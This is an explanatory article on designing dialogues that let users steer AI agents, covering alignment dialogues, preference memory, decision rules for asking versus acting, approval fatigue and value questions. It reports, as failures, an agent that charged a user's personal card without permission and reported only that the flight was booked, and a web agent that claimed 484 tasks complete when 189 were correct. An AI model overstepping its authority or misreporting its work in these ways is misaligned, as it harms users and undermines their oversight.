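# Designing Conversations That Let Users Steer an AI Agent's Alignment

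## What it means to steer an agent by conversation

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on a person's behalf. It plans, uses tools such as a web browser or a payment account, and takes many steps without asking about each one. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and people direct them in ordinary language. People tell an agent what task to do and also what they care about, such as which compromises they accept or which habit they hope to drop, and they expect the agent to act on both. Steering an agent by conversation means talking to it in this way to bring its actions into line with what the user needs or wants, and to bring them back when they drift.

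Maya, an invented user, has an agent that orders her groceries every week. She will pay up to 5 euros more per order for higher-welfare eggs and meat.

### The alignment dialogue

Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) named this kind of conversation in *AI Alignment Dialogues*. The group, at Delft University of Technology and the University of Twente, works on behaviour support agents, which remind people to take medicine, plan their exercise or help them eat better. They define an alignment dialogue as a conversation in which user and agent try to achieve or maintain alignment. Misalignment means that the support does not match what the user needs or wants.

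Their case for talking begins with a gap in the usual alternative, which is to learn what people value from records of what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning, a well-known example, infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, meaning a scoring rule under which that behaviour would make sense. But the records cover only past and present behaviour, and a person who asks a coaching app for help usually wants to change in ways the records don't show. Someone who has skipped the gym since March but wants to go twice a week looks, in the data, like someone who would rather stay at home. Similarly, if Maya bought the cheapest eggs for six years and changed her mind last week, her order history still suggests she prefers the cheapest eggs.

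Chen and colleagues give two more reasons. Users can state their goals and values directly, and an agent that explains its advice in those terms is easier to inspect than one that works from patterns in data. Asking users openly may reduce the risk of manipulation, because the techniques that personalise an app can also steer its users towards the app maker's ends.

The case for dialogue is most convincing when users want to change. For settled tastes, such as a brand of oat milk, purchase history may serve well enough, and a question only takes up time. People in the Delft focus groups kept asking why the system could not simply learn from their behaviour. In response, Chen and colleagues conjecture that users want correct support, little tracking and few questions, and that an agent can hardly deliver all three. They did not test that trade-off or compare an agent that asks with one that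 infers, so the case for dialogue here rests on argument rather than evidence.

The running example is John, who told his agent about his ideal exercise schedule and asked for reminders. Months later he no longer likes the schedule, but the agent keeps reminding him of it. The dialogue that corrects this has up to three stages.

The first is initiation. An agent can open the conversation when it detects that the user is not following the plan, or at a regular check-in; a user can open it at any time. John opens this one by saying that he dislikes the schedule. The next is the support conversation, which is about the help itself. The user and agent reschedule or cancel something, or the agent tries to persuade the user to stick to the plan. John's agent asks whether he has lost the motivation to exercise. He has not, but he wants more variety, so he asks for swimming and less predictable suggestions.

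Many dialogues can stop there. If needed, the agent moves on to a user model conversation about what matters to the person and why. The user model is what the agent has recorded or inferred about the user's goals, values, habits and circumstances. Chen and colleagues do not mark the stages in John's exchange, and they describe the two as closely intertwined and sometimes inseparable. The exchange never openly discusses values, but it does require a change to the user model because John's request applies to future weeks. The deeper stage lets the agent generalise. If the agent learned that John gets bored easily, it could vary his meals as well, whereas a sore knee would call for quite different changes. This stage is also delicate, because participants in the focus groups tended to dislike abstract questions about their values.

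The agent's first guess in this exchange was wrong, and one question was enough to correct it. John's skipped sessions could equally have meant that he had lost motivation or that he wanted variety, and an agent with only his attendance record might have sent him more pep talks.

### What can fail to match, and why

Chen and colleagues distinguish three pairs that can match or fail to match. The broadest is the agent's actions and the user's needs, which don't match when Maya's order arrives with eggs from caged hens. The second is the user model and the user's picture of herself. If the agent has recorded "prefers organic" when Maya cares about how the animals live, the two don't match, even though the right eggs may keep arriving for months. The researchers included a case like this, where the support is right by accident, in the scenarios they showed participants. The last pair is the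 user's actual and desired behaviour, which differ when Maya, in a hurry, adds the cheapest chicken to the basket herself. The agent has made no error, but her choice may mean that she needs a different kind of help or that her goals have changed.

The Delft researchers focus their dialogues on the match between actions and needs, because an agent cannot see a person's self-image and has to rely on what she tells it. They deliberately leave open how to handle conflicts between a person's short-term and long-term wants. What Maya wants on a tight Thursday may conflict with what she wants over the year, and the definition counts a mismatch with either as misalignment. The agent cannot satisfy both, so the conversation has to settle which one it should follow for this order.

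Misalignment has three main causes in their account. The agent's reasoning can be faulty: the record is right, but the agent applies the 5 euros to each item instead of the whole order. The user model can be wrong from the start, as when the agent assumed Maya's offer covered all her groceries. The third cause is change, which they divide into changes in the user's context (Maya's shop drops its free-range chicken), inner state (she is ill and wants no decisions this week) and desired behaviour (she gives up meat).

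A designer needs these distinctions because the repairs differ. Asking Maya about her values won't fix an arithmetic error, and an agent that rewrites her standing preference after one bad week fixes one mismatch but creates another. The agent should therefore establish the cause of a mismatch before changing the record. This rule comes from conceptual analysis, and no experiment in the 2023 paper tests it. When an agent breaks it, the user tends to have to make the same correction twice, or finds that a single exception has become permanent.

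Many of these causes can appear after a good start, so alignment in this sense needs upkeep. Chen's doctoral dissertation, *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (2026), continues the work and presents alignment as a cycle. The cycle opens with a conversation about goals and values, the agent's support fits for a time and then stops fitting, and a dialogue restores the fit.

A much wider literature points the same way. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a survey in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed 172 papers, 85 of them in full, and found that definitions of value alignment were often shallow or missing. It proposes defining value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents that aims to express abstract values and put them into practice in varied contexts, while managing the cognitive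 limits of both sides and balancing the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups. Balancing the demands of different groups goes beyond the Delft work, which deals with one person and her own values. A single researcher did the survey's coding. Its search ended in November 2023, so the definition reflects the field before language-model agents were common.

### Where a user's words go

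In the prototype that Chen describes, a rule-based dialogue asks the user for reasons. A software module turns the replies into short three-part statements (this person, avoids, running in the rain), which are stored in a database called a knowledge graph. A reasoning module then compares these statements with medical knowledge about diabetes and picks, for example, a family walk over a gym session. Anyone with access can look up what the system has stored.

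Chen's project began before large language models were widely used. In an agent that runs on one, a user's words can end up in four places, and how long the words last differs greatly from place to place.

A conversation steers an agent most immediately through the context, the text that the model processes each time it produces output. The context holds the instructions of the business that runs the service, the conversation so far, results from tools, and anything else the software inserts. If Maya writes that she would pay a little more for better eggs, that sentence can affect every later step for as long as it stays in the context. A new conversation starts without it, and the software may cut or summarise older passages in a long conversation.

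Many products also offer saved instructions, which the user writes once and the software adds to the context of each new conversation. Stored memory looks similar from the outside, but the software or the agent writes the notes and retrieves them later when they seem relevant. Both steps can go wrong. Maya's "up to 5 euros per order" may become "likes premium products", and a note that is never retrieved has no effect.

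The fourth place is a personal reward model, a scoring rule that a system learns from one user's reactions and uses to rank possible outputs. Such models are rare and exist mostly in research. Some researchers build them from dialogue. The models consist of numbers, so the user cannot read them and correct a line.

An ordinary chat does not change the language model's parameters, the numbers set by training. The context, saved instructions and memory notes all work by putting text in front of the model again at the right moment. A provider may use transcripts to train later models, depending on its policy and the user's settings, but this mixes one person's remarks with many other people's, so Maya can't use it to get better eggs next Tuesday.

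An agent's "I'll remember that" is true only if the preference is saved somewhere that outlasts the conversation. *SPEAR*, a position paper from Columbia University (Long and Chilton, 2026), suggests that agents say plainly whether they have saved a preference. In its example, a travel agent tells the user that an airport preference applies only to this booking and has not been saved for future trips. The advice follows from how the systems work and adds only one sentence to the conversation, though Long and Chilton report no trial of it. If an agent omits that sentence, the user usually finds out at the start of the next conversation, when they have to explain everything again.

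### Who may set what

Three parties influence how the agent behaves. The provider trains the model, a business (the "developer" in the providers' documents) builds a service on it, and the user, in this case Maya, talks to that service. Provider limits are the rules that a user cannot change by talking.

The most detailed public account of this division is the Model Spec, in which OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company revised the document on 29 October 2026 because models now take more consequential actions and need to understand human intentions and values in situations their instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers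 direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. If a supermarket ran Maya's agent and restricted it to the supermarket's own range, nothing she said would make it buy eggs elsewhere.

When instructions conflict, the one with higher authority prevails. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes how every policy and instruction carries an authority level. A small set of hard rules binds developers and users alike, so the model must refuse a request for help with a bomb whatever the user says. A larger set consists of defaults. For example, the model should generally agree when a user asks it to make fun of him, because the policy against abuse ranks below his request. The October revision updated this chain of command, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the old and new texts and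 finds them similar in philosophy and in practice, so this outline probably still holds.

Two changes are directly relevant to alignment dialogues. A new subsection explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to infer what a person intends and prefers. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from it: when someone compares job offers, the model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows the assumption and lets the person correct it. The second change makes controlling and reporting side effects a user-level principle. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), user-level items were defaults that users or developers could override. If "user-level" still means that, Maya could tell her agent to stop reporting every small substitution.

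Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, also works from a written document. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) describes the document as a "constitution" of principles that guides how the company's models behave.

A designer should read such documents as statements of aim. CNA reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, and models also fail to follow instructions that no rule forbids. The two cases look alike to the user. Maya asks for something, the agent does something else, and she rephrases the request three times without learning that a limit prevents it. If the agent told her about the limit and who set it, she wouldn't have to keep rephrasing.

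### Five questions for the designer

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework based on a change in how people use computers. Users of older software pick operations, such as deleting a word, while users of an AI system describe the outcome they want and the system chooses the operations. The framework divides this exchange into input, execution and output, and sets one objective for each step. It includes telling users what an agent cannot do.

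Specification alignment is agreement on what the system should do. A coding assistant asked for a to-do app might first describe the app it intends to write, including its language and features. Process alignment gives the user some control over how the system does the task, such as which code libraries it will use. Evaluation alignment means helping the user verify and understand the result. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that a model can give correct answers and still fail users who cannot check them, and that a test that scores only the answers will miss this.

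Long and Chilton adopt these three objectives and add two about use over time. The name SPEAR comes from the initials of all five.

| Objective | Question | In Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | How do user and agent reach a shared understanding of the goal? | Does "higher-welfare" mean free-range or organic? |
| Process | When should the agent act, ask, defer or pause? | The usual chicken is sold out: replace it or ask? |
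| Evaluation | How do both sides agree on what counts as success? | Does the receipt show how much of the 5 euros went on eggs and meat? |
| Adaptation | What should the agent carry forward, and what should it drop? | Does one cheap order in December change the standing rule? |
| Recalibration | How do users adjust their trust and habits as they learn what the agent can do? | Should Maya still check the basket? |

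Process matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent can finish the task and still overstep. In one of Long and Chilton's scenarios, a user asks an agent to book a flight to a conference, but the company payment account has expired. The agent treats its permission to book the flight as permission to choose who pays. It charges the user's personal card, which it finds saved on the booking page, and reports only that the flight is booked.

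In Long and Chilton's adaptation example, a traveller accepts a more distant airport because it saves 100 dollars. The agent stores this trade-off and proposes it again. The traveller accepts out of convenience, and after a few trips the trade-off has become a default that nobody chose. Repeated acceptance is weak evidence that a rule still suits the person, so Long and Chilton want users to be able to edit stored preferences and want the agent to ask occasionally whether to keep them.

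Long and Chilton use illustrative scenarios, and Terry and colleagues use case studies of existing systems, so designers can use the five questions to decide where to look for failures, but not to establish that a particular design prevents them. Designers can most easily overlook recalibration because it concerns a change in the user. After ten good orders, Maya may stop reading the basket, which is sensible if the agent reliably flags its substitutions but a mistake if it has never had to make one.

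## Deciding when to ask, act or stop

Suppose Maya's agent is filling her basket and finds that her usual free-range chicken has sold out. The agent can act, for instance by adding another brand of free-range chicken, or ask whether she wants that brand. It can defer the choice by finishing the rest of the order before coming back to the chicken, or pause the whole order until she replies. If she has ignored two messages or told it to leave her alone, it can end the conversation and order no chicken.

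*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two ways Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a user's input. With confirmation, the user approves a proposed action. With return of control, the user changes the details or adds information before anything happens. Maya can confirm a replacement with one tap, but if the agent has no good candidate, letting her choose saves her from rejecting three bad ones.

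### Who opens the conversation, and who ends it

Chen and colleagues let the user, the agent or a scheduled check-in start an alignment dialogue, and a designer probably needs all three. Maya can complain only about what she notices. An agent that waits for unexpected behaviour will miss a change of mind that her orders don't yet reflect. A check-in can catch that change, but it takes up her attention even when nothing is wrong.

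An agent that starts the conversation can easily sound accusing. One of the 13 people in the Delft focus groups found it rude when the agent pointed out the user's behaviour and then asked a lot of questions. Participants also disagreed about how often they wanted to hear from it. One wanted the agent to ask about exercise every time, even on tired days, while another wanted it to move the session to a better day without asking. A third participant would uninstall an app that carried on after being told to stop.

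Chen and colleagues let the agent end the dialogue once the user goes along with the plan, or when more persuasion would only annoy the user. Their participants' answers support a stricter rule for stopping, where "stop" from the user always ends the conversation, and a looser rule for starting, where the user can set how often the agent asks questions. These answers are opinions about written scenarios from a small, young group, so they show that preferences differ but not how common each preference is.

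### What a question is worth

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research treated the choice between acting and asking as a calculation. His program LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment.

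Each option has an expected utility, which is the value of its possible outcomes weighted by how likely they are. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then:

expected utility of acting = p × u(acting when wanted) + (1 − p) × u(acting when unwanted)

Asking and doing nothing have formulas of the same form. Plotted against p, all three formulas are straight lines, and the best option at any p is the one with the highest line. Acting has the best outcome if the guess is right and the worst if it is wrong, so asking tends to be best at intermediate values of p. This gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and one between asking and acting.

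A shorter rule follows from counting losses against the best outcome. Acting costs nothing when the agent's guess is right and L when it is wrong, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. Asking costs c either way, because the answer puts the agent right. The agent should therefore ask when:

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose the agent is 80% sure that Maya would accept the other brand (p = 0.8). An unwanted chicken wastes 6 euros (L = 6), and a message during her evening is as bad for her as losing 50 cents (c = 0.50). Acting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 6 = 1.20 euros, which is more than 0.50, so the agent asks. It should act without asking only when p is above 1 − 0.50/6, or about 0.917.

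Leaving the chicken out might also cause Maya 4 euros' worth of inconvenience if she would have wanted the replacement, so the expected loss is p × 4. The table gives the expected loss in euros for three levels of confidence.

| Chance that she wants the replacement | Leave it out | Ask | Add it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 5.40 | Leave it out |
| 0.80 | 3.20 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Ask |
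| 0.95 | 3.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Add it |

The short rule works only if the answer settles the matter, and often it won't. Maya may reply "whatever is easiest", or she may reply after the order has closed. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) uses the more general form, in which a question is worth the expected result of the best action after the answer, minus the expected result of the best action now. If only four in ten of Maya's answers settled anything, the question would save an average of 0.4 × 1.20 = 0.48 euros and cost 0.50, so the agent would do better not to ask.

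The threshold for acting also depends on the situation. In Horvitz's account, it rises when the user is deep in other work, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is rushed, because a missed chance to help does more harm. He also found that people spent longer on longer emails before they were ready for help with scheduling, so LookOut could wait longer to offer help when the message was longer. If nobody answered, it withdrew after a while, waiting longer when it estimated a higher probability that the user wanted help.

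LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. Maya's agent could similarly reserve the delivery slot, order everything else and leave the chicken undecided until the shop's deadline.

Given its assumptions, the rule is simple arithmetic, though Horvitz reports no trial that compares it with cruder rules. In practice, p is hard to estimate. LookOut estimated it with a classifier initially trained on about 1,000 emails sorted into relevant and irrelevant. A language model will readily give a probability of 80%, but the figure is useful only if the model is right in about eight of ten such cases, and a designer has to check that against real orders. Horvitz let users set the two thresholds directly, which avoids having to assign a value to every outcome but still requires an accurate estimate of p.

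### Permission is a separate test

An agent can have a good estimate of what the user wants without having permission to act on it. In the flight booking described by Long and Chilton, the agent charged the traveller's personal card without asking. Suppose the agent was 97% sure the traveller would accept this, and undoing the charge would cost 10 euros. The expected loss is 30 cents, which is less than the cost of a question, so under the rule the agent would charge the card even though the traveller had never let it decide who pays.

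Making L very large for payments would lead the agent to ask more often, but a sufficiently confident agent would still go ahead, and its confidence that the user would agree is no substitute for the user's actual agreement. Long and Chilton argue that the choice to act, ask, defer or pause should reflect the limits of the agent's authority as well as its uncertainty. So the agent should first check whether the user has handed over this kind of decision. If not, it should ask, however sure it is. If so, it can compare the expected loss with the burden of a question.

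The permission settings in current products don't settle when an agent should ask, act or stop. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, several participants described agents that stayed within their permitted workspace but did more than anyone had asked. The study also notes that agents, by design, look for another route after a user refuses a request. That helps when a web page fails to load, but it can also lead an agent to charge someone's personal card when a company account has expired.

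Permission can also depend on several actions together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Maya might approve three replacements at 2 euros extra each and only later see that together they exceed her 5 euro limit. Each request should show the running total. When an agent skips the permission test, the user usually discovers an unexpected result by accident after the task is finished, such as an unfamiliar charge.

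### Whether agents can find the right moment

The most direct test of an agent that stops to let users choose is *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), which involved blind and low-vision people. Four of them first tried an ordinary web agent for a week. The agent reported 484 tasks as complete but had completed only 189 correctly. In another 182, the request left something open, such as a travel date or which of several equally cheap drinks to buy, and the agent chose without asking. In follow-up interviews about a sample of tasks, participants had been unaware in 95% of such situations that there was a choice. Designers can therefore learn very little from a lack of complaints, since users can't complain about choices they don't know about.

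The agent Morae checks for open choices at every step. It separates routine actions from those that involve the user's preferences or reveal details needed for a choice. It then writes questions, such as whether several products fit the request, and answers them from the request, the page and its earlier actions. If a choice is open, Morae gathers any missing details the user needs to decide, then pauses and shows the options.

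Peng and colleagues tested this on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. Morae paused at the right step in 69.8% of the tasks that needed one, compared with 59.1% for Operator, OpenAI's web agent at the time. An agent given only three examples and a written instruction to pause when preferences were unclear paused correctly in 18.6%. However, about four in ten of Morae's pauses came too early or in tasks that needed none. On tasks with no choice left to the user, Morae succeeded less often than Operator (44.8% against 55.5%), which nearly cancelled its advantage overall.

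Ten other blind and low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and the basic agent on shopping, calendar and document tasks. On average, they made 4.0 choices that matched their preferences with Morae, 3.0 with Operator and 1.9 with the basic agent. Morae also took longer, averaging 129 seconds compared with 87 for Operator and 56 for the basic agent, but all ten participants preferred it. The pauses were worth the time to people who could not easily check the screen themselves, but sighted users may value them less. One participant was happy to let the agent proceed but thought others would want more pauses. Peng and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no decision about whether to pause with a graded score, so that payments trigger a pause sooner than scrolling does. This is similar to Horvitz's adjustable thresholds.

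Morae relied on GPT-4o, an old model, but newer work suggests that models' default behaviour is still poor. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested a model on dialogues in which a user refers to an object and more than one may fit. By default, the model asked a question in 51.9% of the dialogues that needed none and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers, such as to add an item to the cart, and only a handful were about which object the user meant. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) adds that a request may be ambiguous from one user and clear from another, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of ambiguous phrases to decide when to ask.

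Training helps agents decide when to ask, at least in narrow tasks. With one method in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, the model asked questions in every ambiguous dialogue and never in a clear one. In one run of another method, based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the model learned to stop after a single question even when it needed two or three. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewarded a model for both when and what it asked, using 25,000 synthetic conversations, and reports that it completed more tasks with shorter dialogues.

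M R and colleagues went further by testing their trained model with people. They hid some of the details in descriptions of photographs and trained a small language model to recover them by questioning a simulated user. Training raised the share of hidden details it recovered from 28% to 78% with the same number of questions. The gain came from asking questions rather than from better guessing, since training made almost no difference when the model asked none.

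In the preregistered study that followed, 76 people tried to reproduce a picture they could see, over 456 rounds, and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.81 questions per round, compared with 4.90 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Their pictures also came closer to the originals, by a small but statistically reliable margin. But the questions were about 21 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total.

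That is fairly good evidence that better questions can save time, but weaker evidence on when to stop, because participants in the human study decided that themselves. In simulations where the model could decide when to stop, it generally asked too few questions, and the share of details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower. The human participants also had a fixed target in front of them, whereas Maya may not know what she wants until she sees the price.

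### Approval fatigue

Every question also affects how people treat the next one. People who see too many requests can start accepting them without reading, a habit called approval fatigue. Computer security researchers observed it long before agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recounts that few people read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and that people accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs by habit. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described the same habit with agents, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure.

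New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reported. A third-party summary by jc-aiwiki puts the figure above 40% for people with 750 or more sessions, and has the rate of interruptions rising too, from 5% to about 9%. The Singapore Consensus concludes that oversight changes form instead of disappearing, since experienced users give fewer manual approvals and step in more. That may be right, but users also approve everything when they are tired. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts Anthropic's text, adds that manual approval was the default setting, so some users may have switched to the setting they wanted all along.

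The harm is clearer in incident reports. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had switched approvals off, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command whose effect the user could hardly judge. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't be used to estimate how often unread approvals do damage. They do suggest that vague prompts add to users' fatigue without protecting them much.

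One remedy is to batch questions. When Morae finds several details missing from a flight search, it lists them in one form with the default values it will use. If a question costs Maya 50 cents, 40 of them from the interruption, three separate messages cost 1.50 euros and one message with three questions costs 0.70 euros. But an agent can't ask everything at the start. A version of Morae that looked for open choices only before its first step caught 41% of them, because many appear only once the agent has seen what is on offer. For Maya, a single message after the agent fills the basket and before the shop's deadline makes more sense than a questionnaire on Monday.

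Standing permissions, which cover a class of actions in advance, spare the user more questions but carry more risk. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" buttons quietly widen what the agent may do. It compares them with approving a whole plan and with sandboxes, which are closed environments where the agent may act freely because it can reach little of value. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, but a sandbox is of limited use when the task is to buy something with real money.

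For groceries, a permission with limits seems better, such as "replace sold-out meat with the same welfare grade, up to 2 euros extra, and show me on the receipt". The agent then has to store it in a form that Maya can find and change. However, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents, which found that permissions set in advance may not fit later situations, and that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and automated review they can't inspect.

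Automated review is nevertheless becoming the norm in programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that, from 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans run in a mode where a classifier checks the agent's actions instead of prompting the user about each one. A classifier can screen for dangerous commands, but it has a harder time with Maya's eggs because the caged-hen option doesn't look dangerous.

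Designers can check their logs for signs of user fatigue. If Maya used to spend a minute reviewing the basket and now approves forty items in two seconds, the agent can no longer learn anything about her preferences from her approval.

### Privacy, correctness and effort

An agent can raise p without asking questions if it watches the user more closely, but Chen and colleagues conjecture a trade-off between privacy, correctness and effort. Suppose two years of order history make Maya's agent 95% sure about a replacement. It acts, with an expected loss of 30 cents. If she deletes the history and p drops to 0.6, acting would cost 2.40 euros on average, so the agent asks instead, which costs 50 cents. If she also forbids questions, she has to accept the errors. On these figures the history saves her 20 cents per decision, and she may reasonably decide that this is too little to justify keeping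 a record of what she eats.

The trade-off is less rigid than it looks. Better questions reduce the effort needed for a given level of correctness, as they did with the trained model from M R and colleagues. More tracking doesn't always improve correctness. Maya's old orders, for example, still point to the cheapest eggs. Questions don't guarantee privacy either, because an answer about why Maya avoids certain foods can reveal more about her health or religion than a receipt does.

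Chen and colleagues report that every participant weighed effort against tracking differently, and they suspect that when and how the agent asks also matters. Until someone tests this trade-off with people who use such an agent, it seems safest to let users choose for each topic. Maya might share her grocery history but withhold her pharmacy orders, and accept a few more questions about those.

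## Asking people directly about their values

An agent that decides to ask has to choose how deep its question should go. It can ask Maya "Free-range or organic?" to learn which of two options she prefers, or "What matters to you when you buy eggs?" to learn a value she uses to judge any such option. Knowing the value helps the agent with choices that have not come up yet, such as a welfare label neither of them has seen. But people often find the deeper question odd, and some find it unpleasant.

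### What the focus groups disliked

Chen and colleagues recorded this reaction in some detail in the Delft focus groups, two online sessions with seven and six people. The participants, whose average age was 26, read scripted conversations between an agent and John, here a 55-year-old salesman with high blood pressure, and imagined themselves in his place.

There were six scenarios: it rains on a day when John should go running; he is too tired to exercise after a busy day at the office; he wants pizza and beer on his birthday; he is bored with his exercise schedule; he cycles to work for the environment, while the agent believes he does it for his health; and he refuses to go to the gym, but the agent keeps pushing him. Some scenarios had two versions of the conversation, which could differ in how deeply the agent probed John's reasons.

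Chen reprints the scripts in her dissertation, and the rain scenario shows the contrast best. In one version, the agent establishes that John won't run or cycle in the rain and suggests home fitness. In the other, it asks why he won't run in the rain, learns that he finds getting wet uncomfortable, and asks, "Does that mean comfort is more important than your health?" John says no, he would just rather exercise indoors and have both. He ends up doing home fitness in both versions. The deeper conversation brought out a value, comfort, but one participant said the question simply made them feel guilty.

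The question would be bad even if it made nobody feel guilty, because John has to rank two values that don't conflict here. Exercising at home serves both. If he had just said yes, the agent would have inferred a false general rule from a single rainy afternoon.

*Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) gives a shorter account of the same sessions. Most participants did not prefer the versions that probed further, and found them annoying or irrelevant even when they understood the purpose. Participants also found it passive-aggressive or sarcastic when the agent showed that it remembered a value, as when John mentions his birthday plans and the agent replies that it knows enjoyment is also important to him.

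Other questions were merely confusing. After John explains that he now takes the bus, the agent asks whether convenience is important to him and says that, if so, it should record that in the system. One participant didn't understand what the answer was for.

Most people objected, but one preferred a version of a conversation because the agent tried to understand their reasoning. Chen and colleagues did not count opinions, so their finding is no more precise than "most".

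### How a question can make someone feel judged

Chen and colleagues used these comments to model how an alignment dialogue affects the user's feelings. The model separates feelings about oneself, such as guilt or a sense of being judged or punished, from feelings about the agent, such as finding it rude, annoying, confusing or unsupportive. If a question confuses the user, a designer would have the agent explain why it is asking, but if the user feels judged, the designer would probably change the question.

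What the agent says can cause these feelings directly, but in the model they also depend on wording and on the user. In the birthday scenario, the agent mentions that John is going to have "unhealthy food", which one participant found judgmental. The agent then proposes a "bland diet" for the days around the party, which sounded like a punishment. Another participant objected to "cheat meal" because it implies the person is doing something wrong.

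The user side of the model includes whether people understand the agent's intention, how they expect it to work, and what situation they are in. One participant was annoyed that the agent suggested another outdoor activity to someone who had just refused to run in the rain. The participant had assumed it would know that being outdoors was the problem. Another said a reminder is useless if it comes when they can't act on it, because they then forget. Chen and colleagues later added personal preference and computer literacy, which they inferred from what participants said rather than measured.

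Under the model, the same sentence can have different effects in different situations. If the agent asks "Is animal welfare important to you?" while Maya is setting it up, she will probably treat it as a routine question. If it asks the day after she bought the cheapest chicken, she may hear it as a reproach.

The researchers don't know why people responded so badly to questions about values. They suggest that values may be too abstract, that this kind of conversation is unfamiliar, that it becomes personal too quickly, or that the timing is wrong. People may also hear a request for reasons as a demand to justify themselves, especially from an agent that talks and so seems to have opinions about them.

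These explanations call for different remedies. If values are too abstract, the agent could ask about concrete examples instead. If the timing is wrong, the same question might work during set-up. If people feel they have to justify themselves, the agent should avoid asking "why". For now, designers can use the model as a checklist for scripts, but they can't use it to predict how users will react, because the participants only read the conversations and were imagining the life of a man twice their age.

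### The six recommendations

Chen and colleagues derived six recommendations from the sessions. The table lists each one with a comment or wish from participants and a possible use in Maya's case.

| Recommendation | What participants wanted | For Maya's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a lapse with empathy | Acknowledge that the user is tired or has had a bad day | Recognise that she was short of time before mentioning the chicken |
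| Offer alternatives | Move the session to another day or suggest less exercise | Find a cheaper free-range cut |
| Give factual explanations | Say that a food will raise blood sugar, not just that it is a bad choice | Say what each welfare label guarantees |
| Choose words and framing carefully | Say how to improve, not what went wrong | Write "standard chicken", without "only" or "again" |
| Start and end at the right time, leaving the user in control | Stop when the user says stop | Accept "not now" as the end of the conversation |
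| Fit the style to the user's preference | Let people choose a tough or an empathetic trainer | Offer a setting for brief or chatty messages |

Chen and colleagues suggest empathy, alternatives and explanations. They say wording, timing and style need further study before anyone can give equally concrete advice.

The recommendations can conflict. An agent that sympathises with John and lets him skip his run is kind, but one participant remarked that not fighting him did nothing for his health. Participants generally preferred an agent that suggested something else to do over one that accepted the lapse. Chen also cites research suggesting that people who are not stressed may build more rapport with an agent that doesn't express empathy. Maya would soon tire of a sympathetic remark about every packet of chicken.

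No trial has compared an agent that follows any of the six guidelines with one that doesn't. They are a sensible first draft of a style guide, based on what 13 people liked and disliked on paper.

### Three ways to ask for reasons

In *Why don't you do what you said you would?*, Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025) moved from scripts to conversations that participants had themselves. They recruited 234 people through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, more than 80% of them under 35. Each participant told a chatbot about a personal health goal and three situations that might make it hard to keep to. The chatbot then discussed one randomly chosen situation, using one of three randomly assigned strategies.

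The exploratory strategy was based on laddering, an interview method that researchers have long used to study consumers. The interviewer keeps asking why something is important, moving from a feature of a product to its consequences and from there to a value. Maya might start with the free-range label, go on to say that it means the hens get outside, and finish by saying that animals shouldn't suffer for her breakfast. In the experiment, the chatbot asked four questions, which participants answered in their own words:

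1. "What particular factors related to the situation influence your choice?"
2. "Why is it important to you?"
3. "What feeling does it give you?"
4. "Why is that?"

The focused strategy also let people write freely, but the chatbot told them what it was looking for. It announced three topics, defined each one and asked:

1. "What social aspects in this situation contribute to your choice?"
2. "What contextual aspects in this situation contribute to your choice?"
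3. "What personal values contribute to your choice in this situation?"

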